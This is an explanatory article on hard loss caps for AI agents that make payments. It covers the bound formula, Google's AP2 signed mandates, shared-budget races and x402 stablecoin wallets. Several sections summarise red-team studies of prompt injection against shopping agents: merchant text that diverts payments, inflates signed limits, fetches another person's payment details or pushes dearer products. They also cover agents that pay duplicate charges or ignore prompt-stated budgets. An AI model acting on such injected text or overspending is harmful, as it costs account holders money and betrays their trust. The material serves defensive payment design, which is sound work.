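# Hard Loss Caps on AI Agents That Can Spend Money

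## What a loss cap limits, and how to work out the bound

A loss cap is an upper bound, set in advance, on the money an AI agent's actions can cost the account holder, the person or firm whose money the agent spends. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by taking actions, such as searching, filling in forms, running other programs and, if someone has given it a way to pay, making payments.

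Software has spent money on its own for decades, especially in financial markets, where trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them. AI agents bring the same problem to ordinary purchases. Nobody can approve each payment when an agent makes hundreds in an afternoon, so the account holder has to cap the agent's losses beforehand, though a cap does not make the agent any better at spending.

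### How an agent comes to hold money

The most familiar way for an agent to spend money is with a card. In August 2026, the financial technology company Mercury launched cards that give an agent its own payment credential, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). But JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers have handed to them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November.

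Money leaves a cryptocurrency wallet when someone signs a transaction with the wallet's private key, a secret number, so an agent that holds the key can spend everything in the wallet. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes three ways the owner can give an agent more limited authority. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) can give the agent a role that permits only certain operations. The owner can approve an allowance, which caps how much of a token the agent may transfer. Or the wallet can check each transaction against the owner's rules before accepting it. Fireblocks, which runs wallets for companies, doesn't give the agent the key, so the agent has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment.

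An agent can also act through a bank account. In Meow's *Spend Controls for AI Agents*, an agent can read balances and prepare payments by default, but it cannot send wires or bank transfers or issue cards until the account holder turns that ability on. A broker can also give a program the credentials to place orders in a trading account, where an order can end up costing more than the money put up for it.

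### How agents lose it

The simplest losses come from errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong recipient's address. Repetition can cost more, because each payment looks normal. The security firm Halborn describes a runaway loop in which a payment succeeds, a later step fails, and the agent retries everything, including the payment. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. The money went on fees for running the models, but the same mechanism can repeat purchases. Retry loops were the largest group in the paper's wider catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries, and the worst single case cost one user about $2,150. Because Khan searched for failures, the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how often.

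Prompt injection is third-party text that changes what an AI agent does when the agent reads it. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. A product page might contain an instruction to send the payment to a different address.

The remaining failure is bad judgement, where the payment goes through as the agent intended but the purchase is a poor one. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) measured this and some of the other failures in *Agent Money Benchmark*. They gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers and real payments in a stablecoin, a token that tracks the dollar. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Agents also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price. In a separate set of research tasks, two models each spent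 $0.0075 on the same price data, but one model's answer scored 87 out of 100 and the other's scored zero.

The models' results varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine repeat charges it met, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The three best models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks. The budgets were tiny, each model ran each task only once, and the authors' company runs the gateway through which the benchmark reached the models. Even if the best models' failure rate of one in 80 holds in ordinary use, it doesn't measure how much money is lost in a failure, which is what a cap controls.

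### The kinds of cap

A *per-payment limit* is the largest single payment allowed. It catches errors such as a misplaced decimal point but does very little against repetition, since fifty $20 payments still total $1,000. An attacker can exploit that gap. *Proof-Gated Signing*, a 2026 paper on agents that trade tokens, includes an attack in which every trade loses about 1.8 percent, which the per-transaction rules permit. In the paper, a budget on the accumulated loss in a session stopped the series of trades. With that budget, the attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in the variants where trades went through, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 with no guard.

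A *rate limit* caps spending per hour, day or other period and resets when the next period begins. A *cumulative budget* caps total spending over a whole task or period. Both depend on someone keeping a running total. A *prepaid balance* is money set aside for the agent, which has nothing else to spend. It needs no separate count because each payment reduces the balance.

In *escrow*, a third party holds a payment and releases it only when agreed conditions are met, so the payer can recover the money if the work never arrives. *Collateral* is assets that a party pledges and forfeits if it causes a covered loss. It compensates the account holder afterwards, up to the value of the pledge, but does not reduce the original loss. *Margin* is collateral that a trader posts against possible losses on open positions. It is not equivalent to a prepaid balance, although it looks like one.

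A *kill switch* immediately cancels open orders and blocks new ones. It doesn't set a maximum loss in advance. It can save only the money the agent hasn't yet spent when somebody presses it, so it saves more if the agent has been spending slowly.

A cap will also block some purchases the account holder would have wanted. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to online services, checks each request against a budget before settling the payment. In its experiments, the check cut spending by 27.3 percent, but only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded, because the system refused those that would have exceeded the budget.

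### Hard and soft limits

These caps protect the account holder only if the agent cannot bypass them. A hard limit is enforced outside the agent and blocks transactions once spending reaches the limit, while a soft limit is a warning or instruction that the agent or its operator can override.

An account holder who writes "spend no more than $100 a day" into the agent's instructions has set a soft limit. The model reads that sentence along with the web pages and invoices it is given later, and nothing compares the day's total with $100 before the money leaves. The agent may lose count, or it may treat today as an exception, whether through its own reasoning or because an injected instruction says to. *Agent Contracts* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing a remaining budget told to the agent as soft enforcement and an outside monitor that halts the agent as hard enforcement. However,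 the monitor in that design counts after each action, so it can't stop the action that exceeds the budget. A hard cap on payments has to check each payment before the money leaves.

Soft limits hold most of the time. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models in a simulated bank. People had written the attacks during a public contest to trick a payment agent. Half the runs had an outside check between the model's request for a transfer and the transfer itself. Where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Uchibeke works for the company that develops the check, and the test concerned who received the money, not how much. The low failure rate is also limited reassurance, because two of the 790 contest sessions behind these runs supplied half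 of the failures, and a real attacker who found an attack that worked would use it again.

A number in a settings file can be no more binding than a sentence in a prompt if nothing enforces it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) checked their own work on software that controls agents and six times found a limit that they had declared in a readable place but that nothing enforced.

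A cap's protection also depends on who can change it. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, confirms a new spending policy with a code sent by email, which stops the agent from changing the policy only as long as it cannot read the mailbox. Cobo, another wallet provider, fixes the limits once an agreement with the agent is active, and Fireblocks advises companies to require two approvers for any change. Attackers have targeted this kind of control on other systems. In *Lessons Not Learned*, Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) studied thefts from bridges, the services that move tokens between blockchains. In four of the seven thefts with known timing, attackers took the money within an hour of a privileged change, such as a new owner or a new set of signers.

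### Working out the bound

Suppose an agent goes wrong at some moment and keeps paying until someone finds the fault and stops it. For plain spending, where the agent pays with money that is already there, the loss has up to three ceilings. The agent cannot spend more than the opening balance plus any top-ups that arrive in the meantime. Within one period it cannot spend more than the periodic limit, so over the whole episode it cannot spend more than that limit times the number of periods the episode touches. Nor can it exceed the cumulative budget. A payment has to satisfy every one of these rules to go through, so the total satisfies them all too, and it can be no larger than the smallest ceiling:

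loss ≤ min(opening balance + top-ups, periodic limit × periods touched, cumulative budget)

If the account holder has not set one of the caps, its term drops out.

Suppose an agent has a $200 balance, one $200 top-up on day seven and a limit of $100 per calendar day, but no cumulative budget. Someone finds the fault after ten days.

| Rule | Sum | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | $200 + $200 | $400 |
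| Daily limit | $100 × 11 | $1,100 |
| Cumulative budget | none set | none |

The balance rule sets the lowest limit, so the account holder can lose at most $400. The second row uses eleven because a fault lasting exactly ten days can span eleven dates. If the fault begins at noon on March 1 and someone finds it at noon on March 11, the agent has had a fresh $100 to spend on each date from March 1 through March 11.

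Ahmadvand and colleagues give a similar formula for bridges. The loss is at most the smaller of the total value at risk and *C* + *r*Δ, where *C* is the allowance available at the start, *r* is the rate at which it refills and Δ is the time until someone detects the attack and stops it. A bridge with a $1 million allowance that refills at $1 million a day can lose at most about $1.04 million if the attack is stopped after one hour. For the agent, $100 plus ten days at $100 a day is again $1,100, with the opening allowance counting as the eleventh day's. They note that if the attacker can lift the limit, the bound is the total value at risk.

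Applying the limit to the last 24 hours, instead of resetting it at midnight, eliminates or nearly eliminates the extra period. Cui, Zhu and Tang (2026) compared the two methods on a test version of the Bitcoin network in *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*. A fixed budget let through three payments of 49,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) around its reset, while a rolling budget let through two. Over ten days, the rolling version of the agent's limit would allow about $1,000, so the balance rule would still set the maximum loss.

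Which rule limits the loss depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. If the account holder had stopped the agent before midnight on the first day, the daily limit would have held the loss to $100, while the balance rule would have allowed $200. By day six, before the top-up, the agent could have spent $200. The daily limit helps early on by slowing the drain and giving someone time to act. From the third date on, the balance sets the bound, and the top-up on day seven doubles the possible loss even though the transfer is legitimate. Cui and colleagues make the same point about an online Bitcoin wallet whose keys an attacker has stolen: the exposure is the opening balance plus everything that flows in, including authorized refills.

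The count has to include payments the agent has authorized but that have not yet settled. Otherwise two payments can each fit within the budget but together exceed it. Cui and colleagues therefore charge a withdrawal to the budget before anyone signs it, and keep the charge in place after a pause, because a signed transaction that has already been released can still go through.

### Where the sum goes wrong

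With automatic top-ups, a wallet's balance no longer limits the loss. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, describes a software executive whose agent paid for its model usage from a wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The agent spent $1,000 over a weekend and started on the next $1,000. If the $200 wallet in the example refilled itself, the ceiling set by its balance would rise with every refill, and the bound would increase from $400 to the daily limit of $1,100. Without a daily limit, the bound would be whatever the card could pay. Scheduled top-ups of a fixed amount are safer because the account holder can work out in advance how many will occur before anyone next checks.

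Caps add up across agents, so three agents with separate wallets on the terms above can lose up to $400 each, or $1,200 in total. They also add up across sessions. *Proof-Gated Signing* sets its budget per session, so an attacker who starts another session gets another budget.

A single budget for all the agents limits their total spending only if each agent's spending is recorded before the next agent checks the budget. Say $100 remains and two agents each ask for $80. If both check the budget before either records its spending, both requests pass and the agents spend $160. Khan ran agents against a shared budget without a lock, and they overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock that made the second agent wait until the first had recorded its spending, they overspent in none.

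The same problem occurs when several verifiers, the parties that check a payment against its limits before letting it through, enforce one budget. Adding a cumulative budget of $300 to the original example lowers the bound from $400 to $300. But if two payment companies each enforce that budget without telling the other what they have approved, each will approve up to $300, so the budget permits $600 in practice. The balance rule then sets the bound at $400 again. If the agent were spending from a large credit line instead, it could lose the whole $600.

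This matters for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for purchases by agents. An AP2 mandate is a signed record of what the account holder has authorized, and the budget rule in the *Payment Mandate* sets a total for a mandate that an agent may use repeatedly. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the protocol's security requirements that every verifier do its own checks and that reuse stay within all cumulative limits. A verifier that sees only its own share of the payments can meet the first requirement but cannot ensure the second. The paper also analyzes an attack in which several agents use one authorization at the same time.

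### Losses outside the formula

The formula assumes that the agent spends money and does not owe any. For a credit card, the unused credit line replaces the opening balance. The formula does not work for borrowed or leveraged positions. For example, a trader who posts $200 of margin on a $2,000 position loses $300 if the price falls 15 percent, and owes the broker $100.

A loss cap also doesn't restrict what the agent buys. An agent can stay within its card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out. The $400 bound in the example applies only to the account holder's losses. If the agent misleads a customer or publishes a confidential file, it may spend nothing, but the people it harms can lose any amount.

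## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: spending limits in signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the account holder's limits in a signed mandate that accompanies the purchase, so the companies that handle the payment can check the limits themselves instead of relying on the agent to report them. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026, which added purchases made in the account holder's absence. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, along with Verifiable Intent, a compatible log of authorized actions developed with Mastercard.

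AP2 doesn't try to stop prompt injection. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent such attacks and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The limits in the mandate therefore have to hold even when the agent is acting for an attacker.

### Roles and mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, though one company can play several of them or even all five.

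| Role | Job | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, puts the order together and pays | Yes, normally |
| Trusted surface | Shows the account holder the terms and obtains consent | No |
| Credential provider | Supplies the payment method and releases a token to pay with | Optional |
| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the order and supplies the goods | Optional |
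| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | Optional |

Ordinary program code has to carry out every check, even in a role that a language model otherwise runs.

The protocol uses two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers the money, and the credential provider checks it before releasing a payment token, as does the card network if there is one. The merchant's processor then checks that the token belongs to the order.

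Each kind of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one finished order at one price, while an open mandate authorizes an order that doesn't exist yet, within limits that AP2 calls constraints.

When the account holder is present, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs the order, and the trusted surface shows the goods and the final price to the account holder, who then approves the closed mandates directly. An account holder who will be away approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The verifiers receive both and check that the closed mandate fits within the open one.

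### One unattended purchase

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for buying a $199 pair of women's sneakers under a $200 limit. An unattended purchase with those mandates would go as follows.

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for one pair of a named sneaker from a named shop. It also drafts an open Payment Mandate for a payment of up to $200 to the same shop. The Payment Mandate contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the Checkout Mandate, so nobody can use the $200 for a different order.
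2. The trusted surface shows both drafts to the account holder, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar, and then signs them. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it, and expires after an hour.
3. The account holder leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs an order for the sneakers at $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures, the amount and the shop, then releases a payment token.
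5. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the goods match and starts the payment, and its processor checks the Payment Mandates again.
6. The processor issues a signed payment receipt, which records the result and contains a hash of the closed mandate. The shop issues a receipt for the order.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed. The verifier can then send the order back for the account holder to approve in person.

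In this purchase, the $200 is a hard limit. The agent could draft a closed mandate for $250, but the credential provider would compare it with the open mandate the account holder signed and refuse to release a token. An attacker who controls the agent can't change the open mandate without invalidating the signature.

### What the constraints test

AP2 defines eight constraints on payments. Four of them determine how much an agent can spend and where.

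| Constraint | The payment passes if |
|---|---|
| Amount range | the amount lies between the minimum and the maximum, in the same currency |
| Allowed payees | the merchant is on the list |
| Recurrence | enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within any maximum |
| Budget | the past total plus the requested amount is no more than the maximum |

The rest restrict the payment method, the company that initiates the payment and the date, or tie the payment to a particular order.

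A verifier can check the amount range and the payee from the two mandates alone. It also needs a history of earlier payments to check recurrence and budget. If a mandate allows up to $200 a month, at most 12 times, the agent can spend up to 12 × $200 = $2,400. Adding a $1,000 budget lowers that maximum to $1,000.

All of these limits are optional. If a mandate allows use on demand but has no budget and no maximum number of uses, the agent can spend $200 repeatedly until the mandate expires. The expiry date is also optional, although AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

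The documentation is also inconsistent about units. The AP2 page on the Payment Mandate defines the amount range's maximum as a whole number of cents, so the sneaker mandate correctly lists $200 as 20,000. But the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number and would be about a dollar if it were in cents. The budget's maximum has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. Both problems were in the documentation in August 2026 and remain.

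Confusing dollars with cents changes the cap by a factor of 100. Payment amounts are in cents, so a verifier that compared them directly with a dollar budget of 1000.00 would test 19,900 against 1,000 and refuse the $199 sneakers, which someone would notice quickly. The reverse mistake is more dangerous because nothing unusual happens until the agent spends too much. If the account holder's software writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the verifier reads the figure as dollars, the agent has a budget of $100,000.

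### Two payments under one budget

The budget rule works only if the verifier has the correct total for past spending. Suppose an account holder signs a reusable mandate with a $1,000 budget, and the agent presents it to two credential providers, each time for a $600 payment.

| Who checks | Past total on record | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | $0 | $0 + $600 ≤ $1,000 | Approve |
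| Provider B | $0 | $0 + $600 ≤ $1,000 | Approve |
| Either, with a shared total, on the second payment | $600 | $600 + $600 > $1,000 | Refuse |

Both providers have applied the rule correctly, and the agent has spent $1,200.

AP2 requires a running total but doesn't assign anyone to keep it across verifiers. The processor sends each payment receipt to the agent, the credential provider and, in some cases, the card network, so Provider B has no receipt for the payment that Provider A approved. The agent has both receipts, and in AP2's authorization model it reduces what remains of the open mandate after each successful purchase, even though the budget is meant to restrain the agent.

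Most of the rules on overlapping mandates apply to the agent too. The specification forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. AP2's security rules require the agent's language model to avoid signing overlapping closed mandates, and require developers to keep the receipts where the model can't alter them. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates or cancel tokens they have already issued, but they don't have to. This is a weak basis for a cap, because the agent that must follow the rules might be hostile, and the companies that can refuse the payment aren't required to do so.

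AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. If the language model can't access the key and the code keeps the running total, the budget is a hard limit on the model. The arrangement offers less protection if an attacker has taken over the computer that runs both the model and the code. The shopping agent's developer decides whether to use it, and a credential provider has no obvious way to tell from the signature whether they did.

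The rule on presenting mandates also conflicts with the recurrence constraint. Taken literally, the rule lets an agent present a mandate again only after a rejection, so an agent that made a successful purchase in January couldn't use the same monthly mandate in February. Developers who want recurring purchases will have to interpret the rule more loosely, and companies may interpret it differently.

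At least one company's verification software doesn't yet enforce these limits. Farigate checks AP2 mandates before payments go through, but according to its documentation, it only records budget and recurrence constraints as evidence. Enforcement is on its roadmap. A customer who signs a mandate with a $1,000 budget would have to read that documentation to learn that the software doesn't enforce the budget.

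### Retries and shared totals

Retries can also make an agent send the same mandate twice. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, February 2026) found that AP2 didn't require verifiers to reject a mandate they had already accepted. The paper predates version 0.2 of the protocol.

A proposed verifier sits between the agent and the merchant and records a one-time number from each mandate. If a later request uses the same number, the verifier rejects it. The verifier checks and records the number in a single step, so two simultaneous requests with the same number can't both pass. It also checks that the task, agent and merchant are the ones the mandate was meant for, which stops someone from redirecting it.

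In simulations, this verifier blocked every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. The comparison verifier inevitably blocked none, because Lan and colleagues had built it without either protection. The useful finding is that the check is fast enough to run on every payment.

Version 0.2 has since added defences against replay. But rejecting duplicates would not solve the problem of the two $600 payments, because they are different purchases with different closed mandates, and each would have its own number.

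*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, gives two ways to enforce a shared budget: check the total in a single ledger before committing each payment, or split the budget into separate quotas. If each of the two credential providers had a $500 quota, the agent could never spend more than $1,000, but both would refuse a $600 payment, even one the account holder would have been happy with.

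An AP2 user may be able to avoid the problem by restricting the mandate to one payment method. All the payments should then go through the same credential provider, which can keep a running total. That provider still has to record each payment before releasing it, as the ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) does. If the system crashes between the two steps, the ledger counts money that the agent never spent. Part of the budget then becomes unusable, but the agent can't exceed it.

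### Are the losses "strictly bounded"?

AP2's security document lists the threat that prompt injection could make a shopping agent choose malicious products or make poor purchases. Google says that with constraint checks, "the worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded."

There is good evidence that the constraints work for a single payment when someone has set them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) ran AP2's own payee and amount checks on purchases that attackers had corrupted in tests on 27 model versions. The payee list rejected all 634 payments to the wrong recipient. An amount limit equal to the price of the requested item rejected all 534 inflated prices and all 567 orders for a more expensive product. But the limit accepted all 597 orders with an unwanted extra item, because the total had stayed the same.

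But the constraints only work if the mandate includes them. Version 0.2 came with two sample shopping agents for developers to build on. Louck and colleagues found that the agent for purchases made with the account holder present created mandates with no constraints, and AP2's software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations. The sample agent for unattended purchases did set a payee list and an amount range.

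This omission is less serious than it sounds, because in the first case the account holder approves the exact order and price, so their own judgement serves as the limit. But someone who has asked an agent to do the shopping may not know what else was on sale, or at what price.

A signed limit can also be higher than the one the user asked for. In an example from Aviv and colleagues' August 2026 analysis of AP2, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A malicious merchant's terms lead the agent to request an $80 limit, with no restriction on who receives the money, and to present the extra $30 as a margin for checkout costs. The user approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80. The verifiers correctly allow the charge because it is within the signed limit. To prevent this, Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out when there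 is no payee restriction, and refuse to sign for more than the user's stated limit.

The camera purchase is one of five attacks demonstrated in a catalogue of 48 threats. Eight of the threats are rated high in at least one kind of deployment. They include manipulation of the agent before signing, attacks that switch a purchase to an older version of AP2 with weaker protections, and payment platforms mixing up different merchants' data. None of the five demonstrations required the attacker to forge a signature.

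The ratings are a poor guide to how much money is at risk. Each is the average of a general severity score and a score for features such as autonomy and tool use, reduced slightly because the attacks were only demonstrations. Repeated use of one mandate is the threat that most directly defeats a budget, yet it scored 6.3 out of 10 with a single agent and 6.7 with several, just below the 7.0 needed for a high rating. Eight independent raters reproduced the paper's severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings, so the method is at least consistent.

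Aviv and colleagues also had no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own and attacked it. Their attacks show that the weaknesses can occur, but not that any company's system has them.

### A dearer product in a valid cart

Even with the right limit and an accurate running total, the agent can choose the wrong thing. *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) pointed out that signatures in AP2's first version protect a transaction once the agent has put it together, but not the reasoning that produced it. The study tested one model on ten attempts to buy basketball shoes.

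Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test in September, using Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They had a malicious merchant add text to its product descriptions. In two of the attacks, the text contained instructions. One led the agent to retrieve another person's payment details in 90 percent of 50 attempts, and the other led it to alter the cart in 56 percent of 50 attempts.

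The remaining attack used a false factual claim, rather than instructions, to make a more expensive product seem the sensible choice. Across 90 scenarios in 15 product categories, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the default model in Google's sample agents, recommended the more expensive product 73.3 percent of the time. The resulting order contained a real product at its listed price, so neither a signature nor a price check could detect the attack.

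Other models gave very different results on the same scenarios:

| Model | Recommended the dearer item |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

All 17 Google models in the study fell between 23.3 and 73.3 percent. The more capable ones were not reliably safer, and the newer Flash-Lite model did far worse than the older one. Claude Opus 5 tended to check the claim with the merchant, turn down the unfamiliar product or suggest a third option. A model can evidently learn to verify a merchant's claims, but a company that runs a payment network can't choose which model its customers' agents use.

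Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages helps much less against product claims, because a shopping agent is supposed to read them. Recent Claude Opus models followed explicit instructions to promote a product in about 4 percent of scenarios, while two Grok models did so in more than half. Similar attempts that used a factual claim succeeded in 71.8 percent of trials across 27 model versions. The scenarios weren't identical, so the comparison is rough.

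The weakness also exists outside AP2. The false claim succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent system and 29 of 30 on another. The same outcome never occurred in trials without the claim. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials where it read the same text on a web page.

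These percentages don't measure how often shoppers would overpay. The success rate of the attack on payment details rose from 32 to 90 percent as the researchers refined their attacks over several rounds. The 73.3 percent counts recommendations, not completed purchases, and a person would still have had to approve the cart in the sample flow. But no one approves the cart in an unattended purchase, and a dishonest merchant would also refine its text.

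### The proposed defence

Louck and colleagues also designed additional checks, called A-VIP. A-VIP protects payment details by stopping the agent from choosing whose account to look up. It also compares the cart with a record of what the merchant displayed, and rejects any change in the price, the goods or the recipient. In their tests, A-VIP blocked the forged lookups and carts without rejecting any legitimate purchase.

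But they accepted all 68 carts in which the agent had picked a more expensive product because of the false claim. A-VIP therefore has a separate rule that asks for confirmation if the cart costs more than the cheapest item that meets the request and the account holder hasn't set a budget. That rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive item where the buyer had set no budget, but none of the eight where the buyer had set one.

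The paper's conclusion that stating a budget removes unnecessary interruptions without reducing protection holds only when the more expensive product costs more than the budget. With a budget of $200, an agent can buy a $190 product instead of a $120 one without anyone being asked, because the system treats the budget as permission to spend up to that amount. The rule also can't flag a bad product if it is the cheapest. And it depends on the account holder reading the confirmation properly, which is hard to arrange for a purchase meant to go through while they are away.

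### Limiting the amount is not the same as buying well

The 73.3 percent result is compatible with AP2's claim about financial losses. Suppose an account holder sets a $200 limit for running shoes. A suitable pair costs $120, but a merchant's false claim leads the agent to buy a different pair for $195. The agent has stayed within the limit, and the most the account holder can lose on that payment is still $200. The actual loss depends on the shoes the agent bought: $75 if they are as good as the $120 pair, or the whole $195 if they are useless.

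The tests with a tight amount limit suggest that a $125 limit would have stopped the purchase, but to choose that figure, the account holder would have needed to know roughly what the right shoes cost. An agent with more freedom to choose can waste more of the limit. The account holder could prevent substitutions by listing only one model of shoe as acceptable in the Checkout Mandate, but would then have already done most of the shopping.

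A payment to the wrong recipient can also stay within every limit. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a finance agent with four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The account holder has approved an original recipient and a replacement for each payment, but at most one payment may go to a replacement. The company then decides to replace the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payments are due before news of that decision can reach the verifier.

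One way to enforce the rule is to cap the total amount that can go to replacements. The cap has to be at least 12 units, or the correct payment would fail. But 12 units is also enough for all three smaller payments. An attacker who controls the agent can send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the three replacements, sending all 24 units to the wrong recipients. Each payment has a valid signature, and the total equals the amount the account holder expected to spend.

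If the verifier instead counts replacements and allows only one, the attacker can misdirect 12 + 4 = 16 units. No rule can lower that amount without blocking something the account holder has approved. A legitimate agent would send the same four payments if the company had decided to replace the recipient of a 4-unit payment, and the verifier has no information about which decision the company made.

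The benefit of counting depends on the payments. It reduced the worst-case loss by 10 to 17 percent compared with the amount cap for groups of 16 to 64 payments adapted from two datasets. The reduction was 2.7 percent in 760 simpler cases, and there is none when all the payments are the same size. Zheng and colleagues note that AP2's rules on overlapping mandates may prevent this kind of mixing, so their analysis applies only where several conflicting authorizations remain valid at once. If the payments could wait, waiting for confirmation of the company's decision would eliminate the loss.

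AP2 doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. Its mandates and receipts provide evidence for a dispute, but it leaves the procedure for resolving the dispute to others. For the two $600 payments, that evidence would show that the agent exceeded the budget by $200, although each provider's own total was within it. For the $195 shoes, it would show that the account holder approved the mandate, the order matched the merchant's listing and the payment was below the limit. The account holder would need other evidence to prove that the merchant had lied.

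## Prepaid stablecoin wallets for agents

An AP2 budget fails if nobody keeps a correct total of past payments. A prepaid wallet doesn't need that total, because the agent can spend only what the account holder has put in.

These wallets mostly hold stablecoins, which usually track the dollar, so a limit of 100 USDC is a limit of about $100. The dollar value of a limit in bitcoin would keep changing. Stablecoins also suit very small payments. Stripe's standard US fee for an online card payment is 2.9 percent plus $0.30, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), so processing a five-cent purchase would cost about 30 cents. Blockchains charge fees too, but Circle lets an agent deposit USDC in advance and then settles many tiny payments in one blockchain transaction.

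### How an x402 payment works

Many of these wallets pay through x402, an open standard that takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code in HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use to communicate. Coinbase's *How it works* sets out the sequence, which goes like this when an agent buys a five-cent market report:

1. The agent requests the report from the seller's server.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required", with the price, the address to pay and the tokens and blockchains it accepts.
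3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer $0.05 in USDC to that address. The agent sends the request again with the authorization attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain on the seller's behalf, to verify the authorization. If it is valid, the server prepares the report.
5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, which moves the USDC from the agent's wallet to the seller.
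6. The server delivers the report and confirms the payment.

x402 moves money but doesn't itself provide escrow. The facilitator never holds the funds, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare explains in its documentation, so nobody can keep them back until the agent has checked the report. A dishonest seller could take the five cents and deliver an empty file. Coinbase leaves refunds to the seller. Anyone who wants escrow has to add it, with a service such as PayCrow, which *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites along with a separate refund protocol.

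The standard doesn't cap spending either. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that an agent can pay without human approval, so the software around the protocol has to limit spending. The paper focuses mainly on privacy, because each payment includes a description that is sent unencrypted to the seller and the facilitator. A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from revealing a confidential detail in the description of a five-cent purchase.

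Some sellers charge by usage, so they don't know the price beforehand. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes x402's "upto" scheme for these sellers, in which the agent authorizes a ceiling and the facilitator settles any amount below it. A budget has to count the whole ceiling as spent until the payment settles, or the agent could authorize more than it has left. Fireblocks recommends fixed prices when the account holder can't trust the web addresses the agent visits.

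### Where each provider enforces its limits

Circle checks each transfer against the account holder's policy before allowing it. A custom policy has caps on each transaction and on daily, weekly and monthly totals. An account holder who sets none of these caps still has a limit of 100 USDC a month, whereas an AP2 mandate with no constraints has no limit.

The check doesn't run on test networks, so an account holder can't test a limit without using real money. The transfer caps apply only to USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, although Circle's agent wallets can also hold ether and other tokens. The caps also don't affect existing allowances, which let another address withdraw tokens from the wallet up to a set amount. Circle counts the full allowance against the caps when the agent requests it, but the later withdrawal doesn't have to go through Circle. If the agent grants a $1,000 allowance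 and the account holder then cuts the monthly cap to $100, the other address can still withdraw $1,000.

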